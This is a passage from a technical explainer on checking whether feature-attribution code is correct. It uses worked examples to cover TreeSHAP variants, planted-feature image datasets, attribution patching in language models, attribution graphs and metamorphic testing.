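Filom and colleagues found that this can reverse a ranking in a less artificial setting. They built two trees that compute the same function and score almost equally on the criteria that training algorithms use to choose questions, so training could plausibly produce either. For 27% of the data, the path-dependent form ranks the two features differently depending on the tree. Calculated from their numbers, the attributions for those inputs are about (−0.49, −0.25) for one tree and (−0.29, −0.45) for the other. Filom and colleagues worked for Discover, a lender, and American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons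 for the decision. In a case like this, the reason given would depend on how the software happened to arrange the tree.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the conditional version from a dataset is #P-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every tree unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Small cases are still manageable. When the features are categorical, Amoukou and colleagues estimate each weight by taking the rows that match the present features and calculating the share that reach a given leaf. This gives the correct 2/3 in the six-row example.

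Whether the path-dependent code is faulty therefore depends on what it is specified to compute. It does not correctly compute the conditional expectation, except in special cases such as independent features, but it may correctly implement the branch-weighting rule. A tester can check this by applying the rule to every subset of features and comparing the resulting attributions with the code's output. For the tree that splits on x1 first, correct code should return (2.5, 1.5).

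### The debate in 2026

Researchers still describe the path-dependent form in incompatible ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) defines TreeSHAP by the conditional expectation, although the counterexample to that definition appeared five years earlier. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) states more carefully that the attributions reflect the conditional distribution "as represented inside the fitted trees". *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the branch-weighting rule itself as the definition, without claiming that it reflects the conditional distribution, and computes the rule's Shapley values exactly. This description is the most useful for testing because a tester can use it to work out what values to expect.

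*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) argues that using background data is more accurate, because the path-dependent form estimates each probability only from the training rows that reached that question. In the six-row example, the path-dependent form estimates the chance of x2 = 0 as 2/3 after the tree has taken the x1 = 0 branch, while the full dataset gives 1/2. "Accurate" here means close to the interventional values, so this is a reason to prefer a different specification. Someone who wanted the conditional version would consider 2/3 correct.

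Huang and Marques-Silva also object more broadly to the specification that SHAP approximates. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and they object when an irrelevant feature gets credit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a tree with two binary features. The tree returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns −0.5 if x2 = 0 and 1.5 if x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

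The zero attribution for x1 is correct. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if we know nothing else, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if we already know that x2 = 1, and these two effects cancel. Correct SHAP code should therefore return (0, 0.25), and changing the zero would introduce a fault.

In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing what it measures. In their version, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, which gives (1, 0) in the example above. Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets and reported essentially no correlation between the rankings, which seems overstated. On their measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, the average was 0.84 for one dataset, 0.7 for another and 0 for images of digits.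 The tools compute different quantities, so low overlap isn't evidence of a coding fault in either.

Létoffé and colleagues also quote He and Shaposhnik, who defend SHAP by pointing to its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in published discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues fairly reply that popularity can't establish rigour. A better defence is that exact values take too much computation for most large models, while the path-dependent form is fast and agrees with the interventional form when features are independent. But real features are often dependent, and this defence works only if the documentation specifies which quantity the software approximates.

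### Data with planted features

On a large network, none of these calculations gives a correct attribution for each pixel, but researchers can arrange the training data so that they know which region is important. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of birds. They first assigned new labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted them. Then they altered every image in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that scores well on new images must be using the alteration.

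Randomising the labels is the important step. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset in which each kind of animal always had its own background. A network could do well on it by using the animal, the background or both, so there was no way to know which the attributions should highlight. Zhou and colleagues also count every region that an alteration could affect, even in images without the alteration, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

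They trained 100 networks and, for the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy, measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods they tested reached that level consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

Checking code with this score misses the same faults as checking it with a heat map. Suppose we know that x1 and x2 are the important features in the worked function. The correct attributions (8, −4, 0) put 100% of the credit on them, but so do the incorrect attributions (−8, 4, 0), (4, −2, 0), (400, −200, 0) and (−4, 8, 0). The score falls only when a fault moves credit to other features. For example, code that returned the input minus the baseline, (2, 2, 4), would score 50%.

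The test can therefore catch a swap of height and width if the watermark is somewhere the swap would move it. A square in the top-right corner would move to the bottom left, and the score would fall sharply, but a square in the top-left corner would stay in place and the test would miss the error.

A low score is hard to interpret on its own, because correct code can score well below 100%. If 69% is normal for a method, a fault that lowers the score to 60% won't be obvious. Comparing the score with that of a trusted implementation run on the same network is more informative.

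A feature that the network provably can't use gives a more precise test of the code. The tester adds an extra input and sets all the weights leaving it to zero, making it equivalent to x3. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley must then give it an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. If the tester gives this input a large value and a baseline far from it, code that reads the wrong position or returns the wrong tensor is likely to produce an obviously non-zero number.

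## How are attributions to the internal parts of language models checked?

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing one of a model's internal values. It is easier to check than most attribution methods because a tester can measure the same effect directly with activation patching and compare the results, even in a full-size model.

### Activation patching

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments). For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (a block of neurons) processes each token separately.

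Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains activation patching with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and records the change in the metric. If patching one head's output raises the metric a lot, that output carries information pointing to "Mary" as the answer.

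Patching code can also be wrong, but we can test it on parts of this example where the correct result is known. The two prompts differ only at the second name, so patching the residual stream at that position before the first layer must restore the clean output completely. Each token in this kind of model draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so the two runs are identical at earlier positions in every layer, and patching those positions must change nothing. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position, so patching that position must restore the clean output completely. Code that patches positions off by one fails these tests. This error can happen if the model adds a special token at the start of the text and the patching code counts positions without it.

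Activation patching is slow. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster for this task.

### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass to get the gradients. For each activation it computes:

estimate = sum of (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the metric on the corrupted run

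The sum covers all the numbers that make up the activation. In the worked function, suppose x1, x2 and x3 are internal activations and f is the metric. If the corrupted values are (1, 0, 1) and the clean values are (3, 2, 5), the gradient on the corrupted run is (3, −3, 0) and the differences are (2, 2, 4), so the estimates are (6, −6, 0). Activation patching gives the same numbers. Changing x1 alone to its clean value moves the metric from 3 to 9, and changing x2 alone moves it from 3 to −3. The match is exact because this function is linear in each activation when the others stay fixed.

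The estimates sum to 0, although the metric differs by 4 between the two runs. This isn't a fault, because patching one activation at a time leaves out the joint effect of x1 and x2. The completeness check for input attributions therefore doesn't apply.

The same issue affects comparisons with Integrated Gradients, which returns (8, −4, 0) if all the activations move together from corrupted to clean and (6, −6, 0) if only one moves at a time. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that software for finding circuits (the groups of components that carry out a task) often uses the first version because it takes much less computation. Only the second version estimates the same quantity as activation patching.

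### Where the sign can flip

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) patch in the opposite direction from Nanda. They insert the corrupted activation into the clean run and use the clean run's gradient. For the worked function, that gives (5 × −2, −1 × −2, 0 × −4), or (−10, 2, 0). Two correct programs that patch in opposite directions can therefore give attributions that differ in size as well as sign.

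Kramár and colleagues also use a different metric, the loss on the clean prompt's answer. The table shows the sign that a helpful head (one that pushes the model towards the clean answer) should get.

| Direction of the patch | Logit of clean answer minus logit of corrupted answer | Loss on clean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into corrupted run | Positive | Negative |
| Corrupted activation into clean run | Negative | Positive |

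Nanda's convention is at the top left and Kramár and colleagues' is at the bottom right, so both give a helpful head a positive number. A programmer who copies the direction from one and the metric from the other gets the opposite sign. Writing the logit difference in the wrong order also reverses the sign.

Many of these mistakes would not change the final scores of Kramár and colleagues, who rank components by absolute value. Their estimate takes the absolute value of the effect on each pair of prompts and then averages, whereas the quantity they want to estimate takes the average first. If a head has effects of 2 and −2 on two pairs, a correct implementation returns 2, although the true value is 0. A tester should therefore compare the estimate with activation patching on one pair at a time, before the code takes absolute values.

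A related mistake changes the sizes of the attributions but not their signs. Code that multiplies the clean-minus-corrupted difference by the gradient from the clean run returns (10, −2, 0) for the worked function instead of (6, −6, 0). This mistake is easy to make because the stored values from the two runs usually have the same names and shapes.

### Scale faults from hooks and normalisation

Programs usually collect activations and gradients with hooks, and both must come from the same point in the network. Each MLP neuron has one value before its nonlinear function and another after it. The arrays that hold these values have the same shape, so mixing them up doesn't cause a shape error. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, so its output goes from 0 to 3. If the metric rises by 1 for each unit of output, the true effect is 3. Code that multiplies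 the change in input by the gradient at the output returns 4.

Normalisation layers cause larger errors of this kind. Before an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer divides the stream by a measure of its size. If that size is 10, the gradient after the division is roughly ten times the gradient before it. Multiplying a difference from before the layer by a gradient from after it gives a result about ten times too large. The size varies between tokens and layers, so this error can also change the ranking.

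Code can also go wrong by treating the size of the residual stream as a constant when computing the gradient. If every number in the residual stream doubles, its size doubles too, so the normalised result stays the same. Activation patching and the full gradient would both show no effect for that change, at least through the normalisation layer, but a gradient that holds the size constant would show one. This would be a fault in attribution patching as Nanda defines it, though other methods hold the size constant on purpose.

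### Shrinking the change

When an estimate disagrees with activation patching, the cause may be a fault in the implementation or the error of a straight-line approximation. To tell which, the tester patches in only a fraction t of the change and compares the two results again. The approximation gets more accurate as t shrinks, so a relative disagreement that persists at small t suggests a fault.

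Suppose the metric is h², where h is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Moving h a fraction t of the way from its corrupted value to its clean value changes it by 2t. The true effect on the metric is (1 + 2t)² − 1, or 4t + 4t². The gradient at h = 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2t, or 4t. The estimate divided by the true effect is therefore 1/(1 + t).

| Version of the code | t = 1 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.01 | Limit |
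|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Sign reversed | −0.5 | −0.91 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Factor of two lost | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Factor of two added | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Gradient from the clean run | 1.5 | 2.73 | 2.97 | 3 |

For the full-size change, the correct program gives half the right answer, while the program with an extra factor of two gives exactly the right answer. Only the smaller changes show which program is faulty.

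The tester should shrink the patch itself, by patching in a value between the corrupted and clean activations instead of the clean activation. Moving the clean prompt's embeddings toward the corrupted prompt's would also shrink the difference between the activations, but it would make the gradients of the two runs converge too. The ratio in the table's last row would then approach 1, and the test would miss the fault.

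The ratio is no use if the gradient on the corrupted run is zero. With h starting at 0, the estimate is 0 for every t, even when the code is correct. The absolute error is then a better check. For a smooth metric, a correct program's error falls about a hundredfold when t falls tenfold. If the gradient isn't zero, a wrong sign or factor makes the error fall only about tenfold, so the tester can look for these mistakes by choosing another component with a clearly non-zero gradient.

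As with finite differences, rounding error affects very small changes. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so a small change in the metric may round to zero. Running the test in single or double precision avoids most of this. The test also can't detect a mistake shared by the estimate and the patched run. If both use a metric with the logits in the wrong order, or a hook on the wrong layer, the ratio still approaches 1.

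### How large is the approximation error in practice?

Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues then studied it systematically on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two situations in which correct code gives important components a score close to zero.

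Gradient-based estimates can miss the effect of patching a query or key in an attention head. The head compares these lists of numbers to set how much weight to put on each token. If nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change to a query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But the full patch may move the attention to a different token. Someone who saw the near-zero score might suspect that a hook never ran. Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method, AtP*, which recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.

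The other involves cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then adds up the absolute values. For a model with L layers, it divides this total by L − 1 instead of L, because blocking a component's own layer removes its direct effect. Dividing by L would give the right ranking but make the scores 8% too low in a 12-layer model.

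Kramár and colleagues also provide a diagnostic for components that the method missed. It patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. From this it calculates an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the method's top 1,024 components. Because the limit comes from activation patching, it could also expose a coding fault, such as an off-by-one layer index, that pushed important components out of the top 1,024. The diagnostic would miss a reversed sign or a constant factor, because neither changes which components are at the top.

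Zhang and Wang express the error mathematically. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian (the table of second derivatives of the metric), then

$$\text{true effect} = \text{estimate} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

For h², the second derivative is 2 and the full change is 2, so the middle term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it to the estimate of 4 gives the true effect of 8. On a real network, one extra backward pass computes this term without building the whole table. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

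They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The "names" task uses prompts like the one about John and Mary, and the "facts" task asks for the next word of a factual statement.

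| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

Errors are much smaller across all components. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1%, and the one-step correction reduced it to 1.1%. Zhang and Wang write that the correction cuts the error on the top five components by 72–90% for attention heads, but those percentages match their medians over all components, and most of the top-five improvements are smaller.

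The error of the estimate also depends on where the hook is placed. Patching a neuron before or after its nonlinear function has the same effect on the model, as Kramár and colleagues note, but in Pythia-410M the median error of the estimate was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. An eightfold increase in error after moving the hook therefore doesn't necessarily mean the code has a bug.

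Large errors can also affect important components. In GPT-2, one head has the seventh-largest effect in the names task, but attribution patching understates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate, was 1.32 for this head. They suggest distrusting estimates that score above 0.3. In the h² example, the score equals t, so it shrinks with the patch. If an estimate is wrong by half when the score is only 0.01, curvature is unlikely to be the cause and a fault is more plausible.

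By the same reasoning, some of the errors in the table are odd. When only one head moves, Integrated Gradients should converge to the activation patching result as the number of steps grows, which is why Zhang and Wang treat it as the accuracy ceiling. But for Pythia-410M on the names task, its error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35. On the facts tasks, Integrated Gradients and the five-step correction both stop improving at almost the same large error.

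The two refined methods may be converging on one quantity while the reference runs measure a slightly different one. The paper's introduction describes patching clean values into a corrupted run, but its appendix describes moving a head from clean to corrupted while everything else stays clean. If the code mixed the two directions, it would produce a gap like this. Other causes, such as reduced numerical precision, could also explain the gap, so these figures don't establish a bug. Applying the shrinking test to a single head would help identify the cause.

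Comparisons between methods also depend on the code for each, because a mistake in an implementation can look like a weakness of the method. Kramár and colleagues published no official implementation of AtP*, so Zhang and Wang wrote their own from the paper. In their comparison on attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* had an error of 2.9%, compared with 4.4% for plain attribution patching and 1.0% for their own correction.

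### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching gives each component one number but doesn't show how the components affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows these effects in an attribution graph. It replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features, many of which match recognisable concepts. For each layer and token, an error node holds the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

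They then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values for one prompt. This makes every direct connection between two features linear. An edge in the graph is the source feature's activation times a weight, and the incoming edges determine the target's pre-activation, which is its value before the feature applies its threshold:

pre-activation = sum of incoming edges + bias

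Ameisen and colleagues' formula has no bias term, but one is included in the general definition in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source library for making these graphs. Unlike attribution patching, this calculation has no approximation error within the frozen model, so any gap larger than rounding error means the code has left something out or computed it wrongly.

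For example, suppose two source features have activations of 2 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5 and −4, so their edges are 3 and −2. If the target also has an edge of 0.8 from the token's embedding, an edge of 0.1 from an error node and a bias of −0.3, its pre-activation should be 1.6. In the fourth row below, the correct weights include division by a normalisation denominator of 2, but the faulty code omits this division.

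| Fault | Sum from the graph | Recorded pre-activation minus sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0 |
| Source activations omitted | −1.9 | 3.5 |
| Bias omitted | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Normalisation denominator omitted | 3.5 | −1.9 |
| Error node omitted | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Two source edges swapped | 1.6 | 0 |

Omitting the activation is another case of the missing-multiplier fault. An implementer could easily copy it from the original paper. Ameisen and colleagues define an edge as activation times weight and say that the pre-activation is the sum of the edges, but the formula printed with that statement sums only the weights.

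A swap still passes this check, as it does the completeness check. But here each active feature provides its own equation, so the graph gives the tester many more constraints than a single total would. The check has to use the full graph, because Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the remaining edges will usually add up to less than the total.

Error nodes can hide the fact that the program has loaded the wrong transcoder. The features then reproduce the MLP outputs badly, but the error nodes make up the whole difference, so the sums are still exact and the logits still match the original model's. The tester should therefore also check how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes, since a sudden rise would suggest that the transcoder doesn't match the model.

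In *One Nonlinearity Left*, Chugh tested the sum on a small artificial model with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. The largest gap was about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error in double precision. A real model run in lower precision would have larger gaps, so the test would need a looser tolerance.

### Checking edges by intervention

The sum test uses the program's own record of the model. A more independent test changes a source feature and measures the effect on the target. In the example, raising the first feature from 2 to 3 should raise the target's pre-activation by 1.5.

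This works only if everything else stays fixed. When Chugh reversed the sign of one feature's activation, the graph's predictions for the next layer were exact with frozen normalisation and nearly exact without it. They were less accurate for later layers, as measured by the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

| Layers after the changed feature | Normalisation live | Normalisation frozen |
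|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.670 |
| 6 | 0.483 | 0.517 |

Freezing the normalisation made little difference beyond the first layer. Chugh attributes most of the error to features that crossed their thresholds, about 20 of the 96 in each layer, which the linear graph can't represent. This is a limit of the method, and correct code has it too. In a real transformer, the attention patterns would change as well. (A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this work, adds a way to decompose attention.)

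circuit-tracer has several intervention modes. Its default lets later features respond to the change, so the result includes indirect effects and shouldn't match a single edge. The library also has a direct-effects mode, which is the right one for testing edges. Interventions return the features' activations after the threshold, so the tester should choose a target that stays active throughout. A target that is off both before and after the change shows no effect, whatever its edge.

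Hanna and colleagues' own demonstrations are less strict tests. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and the "California" features by 10. The most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest, but the result would have been the same if every edge in the graph had been twice its correct size. The library runs on two software backends, and EleutherAI, a research group, has released another implementation of the algorithm. Comparing the edges they produce would test the edge sizes more directly.

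### Models with a known mechanism

Attribution code can also be tested on a model built so that its internal workings are known in advance. In a small version based on the worked function, four hidden units compute x1, x2, x1·x2 and x3, and the output adds them with weights 3, −4, 1 and 0. When the input goes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 4, 5), the units change by (1, 4, 8, 4), so patching them one at a time must give (3, −16, 8, 0). Because the output is linear in the units, attribution patching must give exactly the same result, however large the change. Code that returned only the gradients would give (3, −4, 1, 0), and code that returned only the changes in the units would give (1, 4, 8, 4).

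Tracr is a compiler that translates a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. The tester knows which heads and MLPs the program uses, so activation patching should give zero for the rest. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) provides semi-synthetic transformers for evaluating interpretability methods.

Known mechanisms can also be used to check the tests that researchers apply to circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits, two of them synthetic, for whether the circuit does the task as well as the full model, whether removing it destroys the ability, and whether it contains any redundant connections. The synthetic circuits fitted these criteria well, which suggests that the testing code works. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did not fully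 meet them. One passed two of the three idealised tests, and in two circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference. Published circuits are therefore a poor reference for checking attribution code, because when the code gives a low score to a head in a published circuit, the circuit may be wrong.

Compiled models have limitations as test cases. A compiler may make attention all-or-nothing, which leaves its gradients close to zero. A correct implementation of attribution patching can then miss a query that the program needs, while activation patching finds it. If the compiled model has no normalisation layers, testers can't use it to find the scale faults that those layers cause, and would have to check for them on another model.

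## Which tests work when the right answer is unknown?

A tester who can't calculate the correct attributions for a large network may still know how they should change when the model or the input changes. For example, if we multiply a model's output by −1, every attribution should change sign. Software engineers call checking for the expected change metamorphic testing, and they call the expected relationship between the results before and after the change a metamorphic relation.

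*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced a way to test programs whose results are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns two different distances, it has a fault.

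The review *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) reports that one simple relation exposed over 100 faults in two popular C compilers. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how many faults such relations find. They asked students to propose relations for five Java programs, and inserted small faults, such as a changed arithmetic operator, into each program. They compared the results with a lower benchmark, random tests that detected only crashes, and an upper benchmark, random tests with known answers. On average, three to six relations per program closed at least 90% of the gap between the benchmarks.

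### Relations for attributions

The table gives nine relations for Integrated Gradients. Each starts from the worked function at x = (3, 2, 5), where the correct attributions are (8, −4, 0).

| Change | Correct result after the change | A fault that breaks the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the output by −1 | (−8, 4, 0) | Absolute values taken |
| Multiply the output by 2 | (16, −8, 0) | Training loss explained instead of the logit |
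| Supply the features in the order x1, x3, x2 | (8, 0, −4) | First two features swapped |
| Change x3 from 5 to 50 | (8, −4, 0) | Input minus baseline returned |
| Add 31 other inputs to the batch | (8, −4, 0) | Output averaged over the batch |
| Rewrite f as x1·(3 + x2) − 4·x2 | (8, −4, 0) | Framework uses a wrong derivative for one operation |
| Store x1 multiplied by 10, and divide by 10 inside the model | (8, −4, 0) | Multiplier missing |
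| Add 10 to every input and baseline value, and subtract it inside the model | (8, −4, 0) | Input used as multiplier |
| Use 100 steps instead of 50 | (8, −4, 0) | Steps summed, not averaged |

All of these tests work on a large network, because the tester can make the change by wrapping the network in a few lines of code. In the seventh row, a program without the multiplier returns 4 for x1 before the change and 0.4 after it. In the eighth row, a program that multiplies by the input returns (12, −4, 0) before the change and (52, −24, 0) after it.

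Some new feature orders can hide a fault. Suppose the code swaps the first two features, and the tester's new order also swaps them. The faulty code returns (−4, 8, 0) before the reordering and (8, −4, 0) after it. The second result is the first with its first two entries exchanged, which is what the relation requires, so the test misses the fault. With the order x1, x3, x2, the relation requires (−4, 0, 8) but the code returns (0, 8, −4), so the test catches it. Trying a few random orders makes it unlikely that a swap will go unnoticed.

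The batch relation can also find a fault that the completeness check misses. In the max-pooling bug described earlier, Captum used the first example's gradient for the whole batch wherever the input and the baseline gave nearly identical activations. The activations can match this closely when two features change in opposite directions and their effects cancel. The features' attributions then sum to about zero whatever gradient the code uses, so the completeness check passes. But the same input would get different attributions when explained alone and when placed second in a batch.

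### When correct code breaks a relation

Chen and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property, one that follows logically from the algorithm. A relation that holds for Integrated Gradients may therefore be wrong for another method. For example, reversing the sign of a model's output reverses the sign of its Integrated Gradients attributions, but correct code for guided backpropagation can break this relation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, the code returns 0 because the gradient that reaches the ReLU is negative and the method discards it. With the output's sign reversed, that gradient is positive, so the code returns −1.

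Conditional Shapley values can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model doesn't use, so changing that feature may change correct attributions. DeepLIFT, LRP and the path-dependent form of TreeSHAP can give different attributions to two models that compute the same function, so the rewriting relation doesn't apply to them. The batch relation assumes that the model processes each input separately, which some networks don't do in training mode. A tester should derive each relation from the method's specification before treating a violation as a bug.

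### Why a constant factor passes

None of the nine relations can detect a reversed sign. To see why, write A₁ for the correct attributions before a change and A₂ for those after it. Each relation has the form A₂ = T(A₁), where T reverses the signs, doubles the values, reorders them or leaves them alone. If we multiply the attributions by a constant c before applying T, we get the same result as multiplying by c afterwards. So if the code returns c times the correct attributions in both runs,

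$$cA_2 = c\,T(A_1) = T(cA_1)$$

and the relation still holds. This is true for c = −1, the reversed sign, and for c = 127.5, the factor in the Keras example. It is even true for c = 0, so a program that returns nothing but zeros satisfies every relation in the table.

The proof requires the factor c to be the same in both runs. If the code sums over the steps without dividing by their number, the attributions are 50 times too large with 50 steps and 100 times too large with 100, so changing the number of steps exposes the error. Changing the batch size likewise exposes a mistaken average over the batch. Omitting the multiplier changes each feature's attribution by a different factor, so changing the units of one feature reveals the omission. A reversed subtraction multiplies every attribution by −1 in every run, so none of these changes reveals it.

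Adding more relations of this kind doesn't help, so at least one test has to check the actual values. For example, Liu and colleagues mention the relation sin(t) = sin(π − t), which a program that returned 2·sin(t) by mistake would satisfy for every angle. Checking the known value sin(π/2) = 1 would expose the mistake. Liu and colleagues describe tests on such special values as very limited, which is fair for most programs, but one is enough to rule out a constant factor. For attributions, the completeness check can rule it out because the required total comes from the model and not from the attribution code.

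For the same reason, we can't assume that three to six relations would test attribution code nearly as well as known answers. Liu and colleagues studied programs for tasks such as finding nearest neighbours and multiplying matrices, where a wrong operator can change the result in many ways.

### Relations between attributions and sensitivity

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied the method to SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near the input. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may do so in different ways.

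They trained 85 models of six types on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. They tested five relations on 50 inputs per dataset by changing features slightly and measuring the effect on the prediction. The table shows how often each relation failed.

| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
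|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature with a larger attribution affects the prediction more | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | almost no cases |
| Features with low attributions have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
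| The top two attributions have the same ratio as the two features' effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation applied to at most 12% of the model pairs. It has one part for each model, and both must hold. If each part held half the time at random, 75% of cases would violate the relation, so the observed violation rates are close to chance. Spieker and colleagues take this as a sign that differences between explanations often come from the explainer instead of the models.

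Does a violation mean that the explainer is faulty? In one place, Spieker and colleagues say that it indicates an unreliable explainer, but later they say that it need not be a failure of the explainer. The second statement is right, because correct attributions can violate these relations. On the worked function at (2, 4, 5), the correct attributions are (5, −10, 0), so x2 ranks first. But raising x1 by 1 changes the output by 7, while raising x2 by 1 changes it by only −2. (The study's score compares only the highest- and lowest-ranked features, so these attributions would pass with x3 in the model and fail without it.)

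A program that left out the multiplier would return (5, −2.5, 0), which ranks x1 first and satisfies the relation. It passes here because its results are average gradients, which are closer to what the relation measures. The relation measures the effect of a small change from the current input, while a correct attribution gives credit for the whole change from the baseline. The fifth relation has the same problem even on a linear model. For the model 3·x1 − 4·x2, if x1 increases by 1 from its baseline and x2 by 4, the correct attributions are 3 and −16, but equal small changes in the two features have effects in the ratio 3 to −4.

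Spieker and colleagues also rescaled all attributions to run from 0 to 1, so a coding error that multiplied every attribution by a constant wouldn't have affected the results. Their study can help someone who wants explanations that reflect local sensitivity, but it can't show whether SHAP or LIME has a coding fault or departs from its own definition.

### Many generated inputs

A relation that holds for one input may fail for another. Property-based testing therefore generates hundreds of random inputs and checks a relation, or any other required property, on all of them. For attribution code, the test can generate the models too. Take random coefficients for a model of the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c·x1·x2. Integrated Gradients should then give x1

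$$a\,(x_1 - x'_1) + c\,(x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}$$

With a = 3, b = −4, c = 1 and the usual input and baseline, this is 6 + 2 = 8. Because the formula gives actual values, the test can detect reversed signs and wrong constant factors as well as the faults that break relations.

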